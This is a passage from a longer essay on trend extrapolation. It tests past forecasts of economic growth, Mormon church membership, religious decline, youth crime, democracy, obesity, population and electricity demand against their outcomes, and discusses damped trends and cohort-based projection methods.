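China's income per person grew by 9.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, and India's by 6.0 percent. Pritchett and Summers estimated how fast the two countries would grow if they followed the pattern of others with similar growth and income. Their equation gave 5.0 percent a year for China and 4.2 percent for India from 2013 to 2023. If the old rates continued, the two economies together would gain $42 trillion more in yearly output by 2033 than if they slowed in the usual way.

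According to official national accounts, income per person grew by roughly 5.5 percent a year in China over that decade and by a little under 5 percent in India. Both countries grew about half a point faster than the regression forecast but slower than their old trends, China by more than four points. The regression was far more accurate than extrapolation for China but only somewhat more accurate for India, whose earlier growth had been closer to average. Many economists suspect that China's official figures overstate its growth, which would put actual growth even closer to the regression forecast.

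The forecast was less impressive on timing. In 2013 the IMF expected Chinese income per person to grow by 6.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, and it grew by about that much. Indian income per person grew faster than the 5.1 percent a year the IMF had forecast. Most of the shortfall came after 2018, and part of it was due to the pandemic, which no growth regression could have foreseen. Pritchett and Summers had said they were much surer that growth would slow than of why or when.

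Two countries are a small test, but the authors published their forecast in advance, and it went against prevailing opinion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was forecasting growth of 6.6 percent a year for China and 6.7 percent for India from 2011 to 2030.

### Why some trends held

The trends that held were in countries already growing at close to the average rate. Across countries and decades, growth in income per person has averaged about 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The United States was growing by 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and Denmark by 1.90 percent before 1916. Even if American growth had moved to 2 percent in 1929, income per person in 1987 would have differed from the extended trend by only 12 percent. For Brazil in 1980, applying a coefficient of 0.3 to the gap between its trend growth and the average gives a forecast of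 3 percent a year, compared with 5.2 percent from the trend. After twenty years, the trend forecast of income per person is 57 percent higher than the forecast using the coefficient.

It also helps if the fitted years include several booms and slumps, as they do in the long American window. Growth that comes from rebuilding after a war, or from catching up with richer countries, slows as the gap closes, and it is hard to tell from the series when this will happen. A forecaster can check all of this in advance, but not whether a country will still be among the richest in eighty years.

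The two kinds of evidence lead to different forecasts for the United States today. Income has grown by 1.26 percent a year since 2007. Regression to the mean suggests a recovery to between 1.8 and 2 percent, while Jones's theory suggests a further decline as the temporary sources of growth run out. The regressions draw mostly on poorer countries, many of them recovering from crises or catching up, so they are weaker evidence about a country at the economic frontier. But only 25 years of slow growth support the theory, and the faster growth since 2019 counts a little against it. Over fifty years, growth of 1.9 percent a year would multiply income by 2.6, and Gordon's 0.9 percent would multiply it by 1.6.

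## Checking the method against religion, crime and other social measures

Rodney Stark's hundred-year projection of Mormon membership began with a much higher growth rate than the income trends that continued, and 45 of those years have passed.

### The Mormon projection

Stark's two projections start from the 4.6 million members of 1980 and grow exponentially. At 30 percent a decade, membership reaches 64 million in 2080, and at 50 percent it reaches 267 million. Both rates are below the 61 percent a decade of the thirty years before 1980. The higher rate is close to the church's average of 49 percent a decade from 1840 to 1980, according to the membership table that Stark published later.

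| End of year | Low path (millions) | High path (millions) | Reported members (millions) | Reported, compared with the high path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 12% above |
| 1995 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 11% above |
| 1999 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7% above |
| 2010 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 13.3 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 29% below |
| 2025 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 38% below |

For twenty years the projection looked too cautious. Stark (1996), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that membership was almost a million above his highest projection. Two years later he told the Mormon History Association that the church had already passed his high estimate for 1999, and that 267 million might be too low, according to Deseret News. Believers welcomed the projection. The historian Jan Shipps told The Christian Century that the church "bought into that prediction hook, line and sinker",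 and the sociologist Armand Mauss wrote in *Guest Editor's Introduction* (1996) that speakers often quoted the figures from the pulpit.

But growth had slowed before Stark published his check. Membership rose by 67 percent in the 1980s. From 1990 to 1995 it grew at a pace of 48 percent a decade, just under the high path's rate, and from 1995 to 1999 at 39 percent. The total stayed above the path for years afterwards because of the lead it had built up in the 1980s. Checks on the 1960 doomsday formula went wrong in the same way, by comparing totals after actual growth had already fallen below the predicted rate. In a later book chapter, Stark still described membership in 2003 as "substantially higher" than his most optimistic projection. It was 12.0 million against a projected 11.8 million, a lead of less than 2 percent that had disappeared by the end of 2004.

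Growth then fell below even the low path's rate of 2.7 percent a year. It averaged 1.6 percent a year from 2009 to 2019, or 17 percent over the decade, and dropped to 0.6 percent during the pandemic.

Membership growth has recovered since 2022. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reported 17,887,212 members at the end of 2025 and 385,490 converts baptized during the year. The previous record for converts was 330,877, in 1990 (Church News, 2026). Total membership rose by 377,431 (Deseret News, 2026), or 2.2 percent. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A record half-million new converts this year?* (2026) reports that a senior church leader expects 450,000 to 500,000 converts in 2026. It also reports that the independent researcher Matt Martinich expects 18.3 to 18.4 million members by the end of the year, which would be growth of 2.3 to 2.9 percent. The top of that range would exceed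 the low path's rate for the first time since the early 2000s.

Membership is 18 percent above the low path, but it has grown more slowly than that path for about two decades. If growth returned to 1.6 percent a year, membership would fall below the path around 2041. At the 2025 rate, that would happen around 2060. Reaching 64 million in 2080 now requires growth of 2.3 percent a year, slightly more than in 2025. Reaching 267 million requires 5 percent a year for 55 years, a rate the church has not sustained since the 1980s.

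### Forecasts for 2020 made in the mid-1990s

Bennion and Young did much worse than Stark over a shorter horizon. Their 1996 paper, *The Uncertain Dynamics of LDS Expansion*, projected church membership for 2020 from growth in the 1980s. They got 36.4 million by applying the growth rate of the church as a whole, and 121 million by applying each region's own rate and adding up the results.

Projecting each region separately gives a higher total than projecting the whole church at once, because the fastest-growing region makes up a growing share of the membership. Suppose a church has a million members in each of two regions. One doubles in ten years and the other does not grow, so the church goes from 2 million to 3 million, a rise of 50 percent. Another decade at 50 percent gives 4.5 million. Projecting the regions separately gives 4 million plus 1 million, or 5 million, and the gap widens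 every decade after that. In Bennion and Young's figures, the fastest-growing region is Latin America, where membership grew by 235 percent in the 1980s. At that rate, its 2.2 million members would become 84 million in 2020, when the actual figure was under 7 million, and would outnumber the region's whole population before 2040.

Splitting a series into parts often improves a forecast, since each part can have its own causes. But it makes the forecast worse when the parts are small and new, because a few thousand converts can then produce an enormous percentage increase. Bennion and Young warned that no region could grow by more than 100 percent a decade for long, and thought the whole-church figure more reliable. They also noticed that growth had at least halved in every region but Africa since 1990, and asked whether this was temporary or the start of a new trend.

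The table compares several forecasts for 2020 that someone could have made in the mid-1990s.

| Method | Forecast for 2020 (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Each region at its 1980s rate (Bennion and Young) | 121 | 7.3 times too high |
| Whole church at its 1980s rate (Bennion and Young) | 36.4 | 2.2 times too high |
| Each region at its early-1990s rate (Bennion and Young) | 35.9 | 2.2 times too high |
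| Whole church at its 1990–95 rate | 25.1 | 51% too high |
| Stark's high path | 23.5 | 41% too high |
| Same number of new members each year as in 1990–95 | 17.8 | 7% too high |
| Stark's low path | 13.3 | 20% too low |

The church's own magazine calculated in 1993 that constant growth would bring 35 million members by 2020 and 157 million by the middle of the century, according to Times and Seasons' *Mid-1990’s projections for 2020 revisited* (2020).

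The straight line came closest because the church baptized about as many converts in 2024 (309,000) as in 1990 (331,000), although membership more than doubled in between. Exponential growth requires the number of new people to rise in proportion to membership. But a straight line would have been a poor choice in 1980, since one drawn from the growth of 1950 to 1980 gives 9.9 million members in 2025, which is 44 percent too low.

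### Why the growth slowed

In *The End of Growth*, the fullest account of the failure, Stewart attributes it to the assumptions behind extending the growth rate. Birth rates and the church's success in converting and keeping members were all assumed to stay constant, but all three fell. The church recorded between 20.6 and 24.1 new children a year for every 1,000 members in the 1970s, and 5.69 in 2019. Missionaries each brought in seven or eight converts a year in the 1980s and about three and a half a year from 2015 to 2019. The church sent out more missionaries, but the drop in converts per missionary cancelled most of the gain.

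Stark concluded that modern life would not slow the church's growth, because Mormons were doing best in the more secular and industrialized countries. Cragun and Lawson (2010) found the opposite in *The Secular Transition* and point out that Stark had looked only at the church's total growth. They studied Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists country by country. All three groups nearly stop growing once a country scores about 0.8 on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and health. In Stewart's regression for 1997 to 2017, the index accounted for 49 percent of the variation in Mormon growth between countries.

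Economic development cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses face the same conditions and have pulled ahead of the Mormons. The Adventists baptized 1.27 million people in 2017, when Mormon growth was near its low. *Testing Stark's Thesis*, a conference paper from Brigham Young University's journal, notes that by 2000 the Jehovah's Witnesses already had more adherents than the Mormons, in nearly twice as many countries, despite starting some forty years later. Stewart attributes much of the difference to the Mormon church's own decisions, such as baptizing people after very little preparation.

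Causes are easy to find once growth has stopped, but Stewart argues that the information was available at the time. This seems right for birth rates and poor retention, which Bennion and Young list but leave out of their calculation. Stewart's own forecast is a fairer test of whether knowing the causes helps. In 2022 he expected the number of congregations and active members to grow by around 1 percent a year or less, and saw nothing likely to change this outside Africa. Converts then rose to a record within three years. The number of congregations grew by 1.2 percent in 2025, so his forecast is still close on the measure he chose, but he does not seem to have expected a recovery on this scale.

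### Members on the rolls

Stark called the church's figures "extremely accurate data" because clerks update them weekly and auditors check them. They may well be an accurate count of records, but people who drift away rarely ask the church to remove their names, and the church keeps the record of a member it cannot find until that person would be 110. Stewart reports that the church cannot locate about 10 percent of its members in Utah and 37 percent in Chile. Because the figures add nearly everyone who joins but subtract few of those who leave, they tend to rise even when congregations are shrinking.

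According to Religion News Service's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026), church membership rolls have put Mormons at about 2 percent of Americans for twenty years. Over the same period, the share of adults who call themselves Mormon in the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, has nearly halved, to 0.9 percent in 2025. That year's sample of 17,000 included only 161 Mormons, but chance would move the share by about 0.15 points either way, far too little to explain the gap between the two measures.

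Canada's census allows the same comparison using a count instead of a sample. In 2021, 85,315 Canadians gave the church as their religion, down from 105,365 ten years earlier. The church's own records listed 199,534 members in Canada, an increase over the same period. A forecaster would therefore predict growth by fitting a curve to the church's records, but decline by fitting one to the census.

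The gap between the church's figures and those from censuses and surveys is probably wider abroad. Stewart cites research that found 90 percent agreement between them in the United States, over an earlier period, but only 28 percent elsewhere. He thinks active membership may peak at six million or fewer. Active membership is the more relevant number for judging whether Mormonism will become a world religion, and neither of Stark's projections describes it.

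### Religion in nine countries

The best-known forecast of religious decline uses an S-shaped curve. In *A mathematical model of social group competition* (2010), Abrams, Yaple and Wiener modelled the religious and the non-religious as two groups competing for members, and compared the model with census data from 85 regions. In March 2011 the BBC reported that religion might become extinct in nine countries: Australia, Austria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland.

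In the model, people move towards a group at a rate that depends on its size and on its perceived usefulness. Let x be the share of people with no religion and u the relative usefulness of having none, between 0 and 1. If the pull of a group is proportional to its size, the non-religious gain c·u·x(1 − x) a year and lose c·(1 − u)·x(1 − x), where c is a constant. The difference is

dx/dt = c(2u − 1)·x(1 − x)

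This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100 percent. If u is above one half, the non-religious share rises towards that ceiling without ever reaching it. The forecast that religion will die out therefore follows from the form of the equation and the assumption that u never changes, and the data determine only the speed of the decline.

A simple check of the forecast is to fit the log-odds line to the last two censuses before the paper and extend it to the latest census.

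| Country | Censuses fitted | No religion, forecast | No religion, latest census |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 2001 and 2006 | 54% in 2023 | 51.6% |
| Australia | 2001 and 2006 | 31% in 2021 | 38.9% |
| Canada | 1991 and 2001 | 27% in 2021 | 34.6% |

The forecast was close for New Zealand and too low for the other two, where people left religion faster than the curve implied. Part of the Australian jump may come from the census form, which moved "no religion" to the top of the list of answers in 2016. On present evidence this is one of the better social forecasts of its period, at least for direction and for the first decade or two. It is a much weaker guide to the end of the century. If New Zealand's earlier pace resumed, the religious share would not fall below 10 percent until around 2070.

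The model's weak point is its assumption that u, the relative usefulness of religion, is constant. In the United States, which was not among the nine countries, Religion News Service reports that the share of people with no religion fell from 36.2 percent in 2022 to 31.8 percent in 2025. In the model, a share cannot rise and then fall unless u changes. The fall might be temporary, since the youngest Americans are still the least religious. *An improved mathematical model of social group competition* (2011), published within months of the original, let usefulness depend on the size of the group. This version also fit the available statistics well but predicted a qualitatively different future, so a good fit is not enough reason to believe either model's forecast.

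### The wave of youth violence

In the mid-1990s several prominent American scholars forecast a wave of violent crime by teenagers. The murder rate among teenage boys had more than doubled since the mid-1980s, and the number of teenagers was about to grow. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, warned that population growth alone would raise the number of killers aged 14 to 17 from about 4,000 a year to nearly 5,000 by 2005, and that the total could be much higher if the rate kept rising.

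The political scientists James Q. Wilson and John DiIulio used simpler arithmetic. A study of boys born in Philadelphia in 1945 had found that 6 percent of them accounted for more than half of the group's recorded offences. Wilson expected a million more teenagers by 2000, half of them boys, and applied the 6 percent to those boys to predict 30,000 more "muggers, killers and thieves". DiIulio expected 4.5 million more boys under 18 in 2010 than in 1990, and the same percentage gave him 270,000 more of what he called "super-predators".

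None of these forecasts used an exponential or S-shaped curve. Each multiplied a growing population by a constant offending rate, except Fox's worse case, which used a rising one. The United States did have more teenagers in 2005, as forecast, but the juvenile arrest rate for murder fell by about three quarters between 1993 and 2000. The decline had already begun when DiIulio's article appeared in November 1995.

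The 6 percent was also a bad number to multiply by. It was the share of boys in one city who had at least five police contacts by the age of 18, many for minor offences. DiIulio applied it to boys of every age, including babies. By the same reasoning, the 33 million American boys under 18 in 1990 would already have included nearly two million super-predators.

Criminologists still disagree about why violence fell. The forecast did some damage, since during the 1990s nearly every state made it easier to try children as adults. But few people credit those laws with a decline of this size, so it is hard to argue that the warning prevented the wave. In 2012, DiIulio and Fox joined other scholars in a brief to the Supreme Court stating that the predicted wave had not come.

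### The spread of democracy

George Modelski, a political scientist at the University of Washington, and Gardner Perry treated democracy as an innovation that spreads from country to country, as a new technology does. In 1991 they fitted a logistic curve to the share of the world's population living in democracies since the early nineteenth century. On the fitted curve, that share passes one half soon after 2000 and 90 percent roughly a century later. They checked the forecast in 2002 and found democracy spreading as predicted.

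A logistic curve of this kind would put the share at about 60 percent today. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates every country's political system, estimated the share at 28 percent at the end of 2024, when it counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. In 2013 its figure was 52 percent, near the curve.

Much of the fall comes from India, which has about 18 percent of the world's people. V-Dem has classed it since 2017 as an autocracy that holds elections. Counting India as a democracy would raise the share of people living in democracies to about 46 percent. Other organizations judge India less severely, and Modelski and Perry did not use V-Dem's definitions, so the size of the forecast's error depends on how India is classed. Either way, the forecast was wrong about the direction, because it had democracy spreading every year and democracy has been declining.

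This forecast failed because a logistic curve can only rise or level off. It left out the possibility of democracies turning back into autocracies, even though the 1930s had many examples. The ceiling was not the cause, since an exponential curve would have had the same fault and would also have passed 100 percent. The curve fit almost two centuries of data well because it smoothed over those reversals, and a twenty-year reversal may look small in a chart that long. A forecaster in 2002 could not have told from the curve when the next reversal would start.

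### When every American adult would be overweight

In 2008 Youfa Wang, then at Johns Hopkins University, and several colleagues published "Will All Americans Become Overweight or Obese?" They fitted straight lines to data from the 1970s to 2004, taken from national surveys in which examiners weigh and measure people. The lines projected that 86 percent of adults would be overweight or obese in 2030 and 100 percent in 2048. For black women, the projection reached 100 percent by 2034.

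The method added about three quarters of a percentage point a year to the combined rate of overweight and obesity. Starting from 66.3 percent in 2003–04, it gives 80 percent for 2022. The 2021–2023 survey found about 72 percent. For obesity alone, the method gives 45 percent, and the survey found 40.3 percent.

The forecast of 100 percent was never plausible, because some people stay thin whatever they eat. As with Stephanie Seneff's autism line, the method has no upper limit. But the forecast has missed so far because the increase slowed after 2004, not because it lacked a ceiling. A log-odds line can never reach 100 percent, yet one drawn through the surveys of 1988–94 and 2003–04 gives 78 percent for 2022, almost as far off as the straight line. Its forecast for 2048 is a more sensible 90 percent.

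The obesity trend may even have reversed. In Gallup's polls, which rely on self-reported height and weight, obesity fell from 39.9 percent of adults in 2022 to 37.0 percent in 2025 as use of the new weight-loss injections spread. Data from before 2004 could not reflect the effect of those drugs.

### Forecasts that held

In March 2013 the statistician Nate Silver found that American support for same-sex marriage had risen by a fairly steady number of percentage points each year. He extended that trend state by state and estimated that voters in 44 of the 50 states would support same-sex marriage by 2020. By the early 2020s, large polls found majority support in all but a handful of states.

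In Gallup's national polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 2013, or about 1.5 points a year. A straight line through those two points predicts 65 percent for 2021 and 71 percent for 2025, and the polls found 70 and 68 percent. That is a good result for such a simple method, but it covers only twelve years. The forecast will probably become less accurate, because support has slipped slightly since 2022 while the line keeps rising.

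An older success is the economist Jack Carlson's forecast of Mormon membership in *Income and Membership Projections for the Church Through the Year 2000* (1969). He assumed constant growth of 4 percent a year in the United States and 6 percent abroad, and projected 8.5 million members by 2000. In 1996, Mauss called the projections "surprisingly accurate". The church had 10,752,986 members at the end of 1999, according to RealClearReligion's *Record People Joined Latter-Day Saints in 2025* (2026), so the forecast was about 21 percent too low after three decades.

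His arithmetic seems to contain a slip, and correcting it brings his forecast closer to the reported total. Two million American members growing by 4 percent a year for 32 years make 7.0 million, where he wrote six, and half a million abroad growing by 6 percent make 3.2 million, where he wrote two and a half to three. The corrected total of 10.2 million is only 5 percent below the reported one, but both parts are wrong. The church had a little over 5 million members in the United States and about 5.6 million elsewhere, so the total is close only because an overestimate at home cancelled most of an underestimate abroad.

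### Which forecasts people remember

The cases in this section are not a random sample. People remember the forecasts that half of children would be autistic or that religion would die out because they were startling when they appeared and make good stories when they fail. Journalists have little to write about when someone correctly forecasts that support for something will rise by about a point and a half a year.

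The effect on a list of examples can be large. If one forecast in ten fails badly, and people are twenty times as likely to remember a bad failure as an ordinary success, then out of 100 forecasts the failures count for 10 × 20 = 200 and the successes for 90, so 69 percent of the remembered forecasts are failures. The true failure rate could as easily be one in two, because the list would look much the same. Startling forecasts also tend to come from unusually steep trends, which are the most likely to slow down, so famous cases will make extrapolation look more prone to overshooting than it is. There are too few cases here to rank exponential, logistic and straight-line methods against each other.

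One way around the problem is to make forecasts mechanically from every possible date, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. Stark's membership table covers enough years to try this. Each forecast below extends the growth of the previous thirty years for another thirty.

| Made in | Forecast for | Forecast (millions) | Reported (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 1910 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 14% too low |
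| 1890 | 1920 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 10% too high |
| 1900 | 1930 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 33% too high |
| 1910 | 1940 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 38% too high |
| 1920 | 1950 | 1.47 | 1.11 | 32% too high |
| 1930 | 1960 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 7% too low |
| 1940 | 1970 | 1.87 | 2.93 | 36% too low |
| 1950 | 1980 | 2.35 | 4.64 | 49% too low |
| 1960 | 1990 | 4.28 | 7.76 | 45% too low |
| 1970 | 2000 | 9.96 | 11.07 | 10% too low |
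| 1980 | 2010 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 37% too high |
| 1990 | 2020 | 35.6 | 16.7 | 114% too high |

Six forecasts are too high and six too low, and the typical error is about 35 percent. The two most recent forecasts that were too high resemble the ones people argue about. The forecasts of 1940 to 1960 were too low by almost as much and would have made the church's later growth look impossible, but no one became known for making them. The errors also stay in the same direction for decades, so a forecaster who checked the method in 1990 against the latest four results would have found it too low every time.

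Even this test uses a movement that survived. Stark wrote that almost all new religious movements are "doomed to obscurity from the start", and he studied the Mormons because they were a rare exception. A forecaster in 1850 would have had a dozen fast-growing American sects to choose from, including the splinter group of perhaps two thousand people who followed James Strang to Wisconsin after Joseph Smith's death. Most of those sects left no membership figures that could be used to test the method.

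## Adjusting the forecast and deciding how far to rely on it

Mechanical thirty-year forecasts of Mormon membership typically missed by about 35 percent, but they cover only one church. Judging trend forecasts in general requires a large collection of old forecasts on many subjects and their outcomes. Few researchers have put one together, and the results are hard to interpret.

### What studies of past forecasts found

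Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose 17 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and a book that Herman Kahn co-wrote about the year 2000. One had no forecasts of its own. The other 16 contained 761 forecasts clear enough to check, and the researchers could establish the outcomes of 57 percent of them.

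A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend qualitatively | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
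| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess | – | 21% |

*Two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each are left out.*

Trend extrapolation has the highest success rate, but the comparison partly reflects differences between documents rather than methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 RAND report. Half the successful trend extrapolations come from a single NASA report, in which 19 of 28 forecasts were correct. In the other two documents that used trend extrapolation, 19 of 50 forecasts were correct, or 38 percent, the same rate as for the models.

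The success rate hardly changed with the horizon, at 34 percent for ten years, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. But the allowance for error grew from three years either side at ten years to nine at thirty, which made long forecasts easier to get right by chance. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones did little better, if at all.

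Scoring forecasts by date also works badly for slow-growing series. If a series grows by 0.5 percent a year, a forecast that is 5 percent too high comes true ten years late and probably counts as a failure.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, found its results difficult to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast, for example, put "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few studies compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extension of the previous trend. A fitted curve at least gives a number and a date that anyone can check, and it can serve as a baseline for judging more elaborate forecasts.

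Expert knowledge seems to help with some long-range questions. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

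The best-known study of why forecasts fail is Ascher (1978), *Forecasting*, which examined fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Ascher concluded that a forecast's core assumptions matter more than its method, and that outdated assumptions were a main cause of error. Forecasters kept using assumptions that newer data had contradicted, a habit he called assumption drag.

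*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range energy forecasts, gives an example of how much a forecast can depend on its assumptions. A research institute in Austria spent several years and millions of dollars on a model of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the model's key inputs.

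Outdated assumptions are still common. AEI's *Take the Under*, a commentary from an American think tank, points out that one standard scenario in climate research has world population approaching 13 billion in 2100 and still rising. The UN's median projection for that year is 10.2 billion. Researchers published almost 1,500 papers on the higher-population scenario in part of one year.

### Damping the trend

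A forecaster who expects growth to slow, but cannot say when, can make the growth rate shrink a little each year. This is a damped trend. If y is the latest value, r the growth rate and φ a damping factor between 0 and 1, the forecast for h years ahead is

y·exp(r(φ + φ² + … + φ^h))

The growth rate is rφ in the first year, rφ² in the second, and so on. The sum in the inner brackets equals φ(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ).

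With initial growth of 2 percent a year and an annual damping factor of 0.98, the growth rate falls to 1.6 percent after ten years and 0.7 percent after fifty. Fifty years of damped growth add up to about 31.2 years at the full rate, so the level rises to exp(0.02 × 31.2), or about 1.9 times its starting value, compared with 2.7 times without damping.

| Years ahead | No damping | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.95 |
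|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 2.19 | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 3.51 | 2.34 | 1.46 |

*Growth from a starting value of 1 at an initial rate of 2 percent a year.*

Choosing a damping factor φ also sets a ceiling on the forecast, which the forecaster may not notice, because the sum φ + φ² + φ³ + … can never exceed φ/(1 − φ). With a factor of 0.98, that limit is 49 years' worth of growth, so the forecast for a series growing by 2 percent a year can never rise above 2.7 times its present level. With 0.99, the ceiling is 7.2 times.

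Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published the damped-trend method in 1985, and it has done well in forecasting competitions, which are large out-of-sample tests. In the 2018 M4 competition, which used 100,000 series, the standard method with a straight-line trend had an average error of 13.8 percent. Damping the trend, the only difference between the two methods, cut this to 12.7 percent.

M4's forecasts ran only six years ahead for yearly series and 18 months ahead for monthly series, though. Over six years, a factor of 0.98 lowers the forecast for a series growing by 2 percent a year by only 0.8 percent, so the competition provides almost no evidence on whether 0.98 is right for fifty years. Software that chooses the factor from short-range errors can also damp the trend far too strongly. With a factor of 0.9, the forecast for a series growing by 2 percent a year would never rise more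 than 20 percent above the series' present level.

Damping would have improved a 1970 forecast of world population in 2020. Extending the growth of the previous twenty years without damping gives a figure 25 percent too high. A damping factor of 0.98 gives 6.8 billion, 14 percent too low. A factor of 0.99 gives 8.0 billion, only 1 percent too high, but nobody in 1970 could have known to choose it.

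The best forecast of American income projects the average growth rate of 1870–1950 forward from 1950, and its figure for 2025 is 1 percent too low. Damping that growth towards zero by a factor of 0.98 a year would have cut the forecast to about half the actual figure. For income per person, it makes more sense to damp growth towards the average for all countries, about 2 percent. The growth rate after h years is then G + (r − G)φ^h, where r is the country's own growth rate, G is the average and φ is the damping factor. This leaves the American forecast almost unchanged but lowers the forecast for a country growing by 6 percent, which fits Pritchett and Summers's finding that growth rates regress to the mean.

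A damped exponential cannot forecast a peak in world population, because a damping factor between 0 and 1 can slow growth but never turn it into decline. The growth rate fell from 2.03 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.16 percent in the 2010s, which gives an annual damping factor of 0.989. Extending that trend from 2020 gives 14.6 billion people in 2100. To forecast a peak, a demographer has to look at births and deaths separately.

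### Forecasting the parts

Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, recommends splitting a problem into parts that add up to the total, such as births, deaths, immigration and emigration. He is more cautious about splitting it into parts that the forecaster has to multiply together, because their errors multiply too.

Demographers do this by age. They start with the number of women and men in each five-year age group, multiply each group by the share who will survive the next five years, and move the survivors up one group. They then multiply the number of women at each age from 15 to 49 by the birth rate at that age, add up the births, and divide them into about 107 boys for every 100 girls. Finally, they add the migrants who arrive, subtract those who leave, and repeat the calculation for the following five years. The arithmetic is simple enough that an amateur's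 model on Resilience, a website about environmental limits, matches the UN's births for each region to within 0.1 percent.

A small example shows how people's ages affect a population forecast. Suppose a country has 60 million people under 30, 40 million aged 30 to 59 and 20 million aged 60 to 89, 120 million in all. Everyone lives to 90, and each generation has its children over a thirty-year period. The table shows what happens if each couple has two children, just enough to replace the parents, or only one.

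| Years from now | Two children per couple | One child per couple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 million | 120 million |
| 30 | 160 million | 130 million |
| 60 | 180 million | 105 million |
| 90 | 180 million | 53 million |

With two children per couple, the population still grows by half, because the large young generation has not had its children yet. With one child, it grows for thirty years and then collapses. A curve fitted to past totals would give the same forecast in both cases.

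Population is easier to forecast than most things because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are already alive. Keyfitz thought in 1984 that demographers essentially know the population five years ahead and have no chance of knowing the population in the 22nd century, so forecasting is about the years in between. He also noted that some accurate forecasts, such as those of falling school attendance and growing numbers of pensioners, did no good because the people responsible for schools and pensions disregarded them.

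In its first projections, in 1951, the UN expected between 3.0 and 3.6 billion people in 1980. There were 4.45 billion, partly because death rates in poor countries fell much faster than demographers had assumed. Its 1958 projection, its most famous success, gave about 6.3 billion for 2000, only 2 percent above the actual 6.17 billion. An exponential curve did nearly as well. Extending the growth rate of the 1950s from 1960 gives 6.45 billion, which is 4.5 percent too high.

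The two methods' forecasts diverged later, when growth slowed. In 1980 the UN projected 8.2 billion people for 2025, which was correct. Extending the 1960–1980 growth rate to 2025 gives 10.7 billion, which is 30 percent too high. The UN's method could allow for falling birth rates because it uses birth rates as an input.

Later projections were not always better. The one from 1968 gave 6.5 billion for 2000. The world total also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because errors for individual countries partly cancel. Thirty-year projections for a single country have been off by 17 percent on average. Beyond about fifty years, the result depends mostly on the birth rates that demographers assume, which they have to forecast by some other means, often by extending a trend.

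Splitting a series helps only if the forecaster knows something about each part. Bennion and Young split their forecast of Mormon membership by region, which made it far worse. Splitting membership growth into births, converts and people leaving would have shown that the birth rate was falling.

### Electricity in the 1970s

American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year for decades before 1973, doubling every ten years. Because a large power station takes about ten years to plan and build, a utility that expected this growth to continue had to start building enough stations to double its capacity. If demand grew by only 2.5 percent a year instead, it would be 28 percent higher when the stations opened, and the utility would have over 50 percent more capacity than it needed.

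Demand did slow to about that rate. Electricity use doubled between 1973 and 2000, whereas growth of 7 percent a year would have multiplied it by more than six.

The forecasts relied heavily on lines drawn on logarithmic paper. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 forecast in which the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to promote nuclear power, extended past growth to show how many plants the country would need. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, noticed that the share of American energy going into electricity had grown by 2.6 percent a year and extended the trend to 50 percent in 2000, but the share reached only 33 percent. The last official forecast of total energy use before the 1973 oil embargo assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year and gave 201 exajoules for 2000, almost twice the actual 103. After the embargo, one of the forecasters cut the figure to 172, still 67 percent too high.

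In a study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, more elaborate statistical models that linked demand to prices and income were no more accurate than extending trends or using judgment.

The California Energy Commission did better by asking what people used electricity for. Air conditioning had spread through the Sacramento valley since the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every home there had it. Few households were left to buy their first unit, so the commission correctly concluded that growth in demand would slow. Its reasoning could have failed if people had moved to larger houses or kept them much cooler, but unlike a past growth rate, it explained why a slowdown was likely.

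Utilities across the country cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, some after spending large sums on construction. The Congressional Research Service (1984) reported a surplus of generating capacity in most regions.

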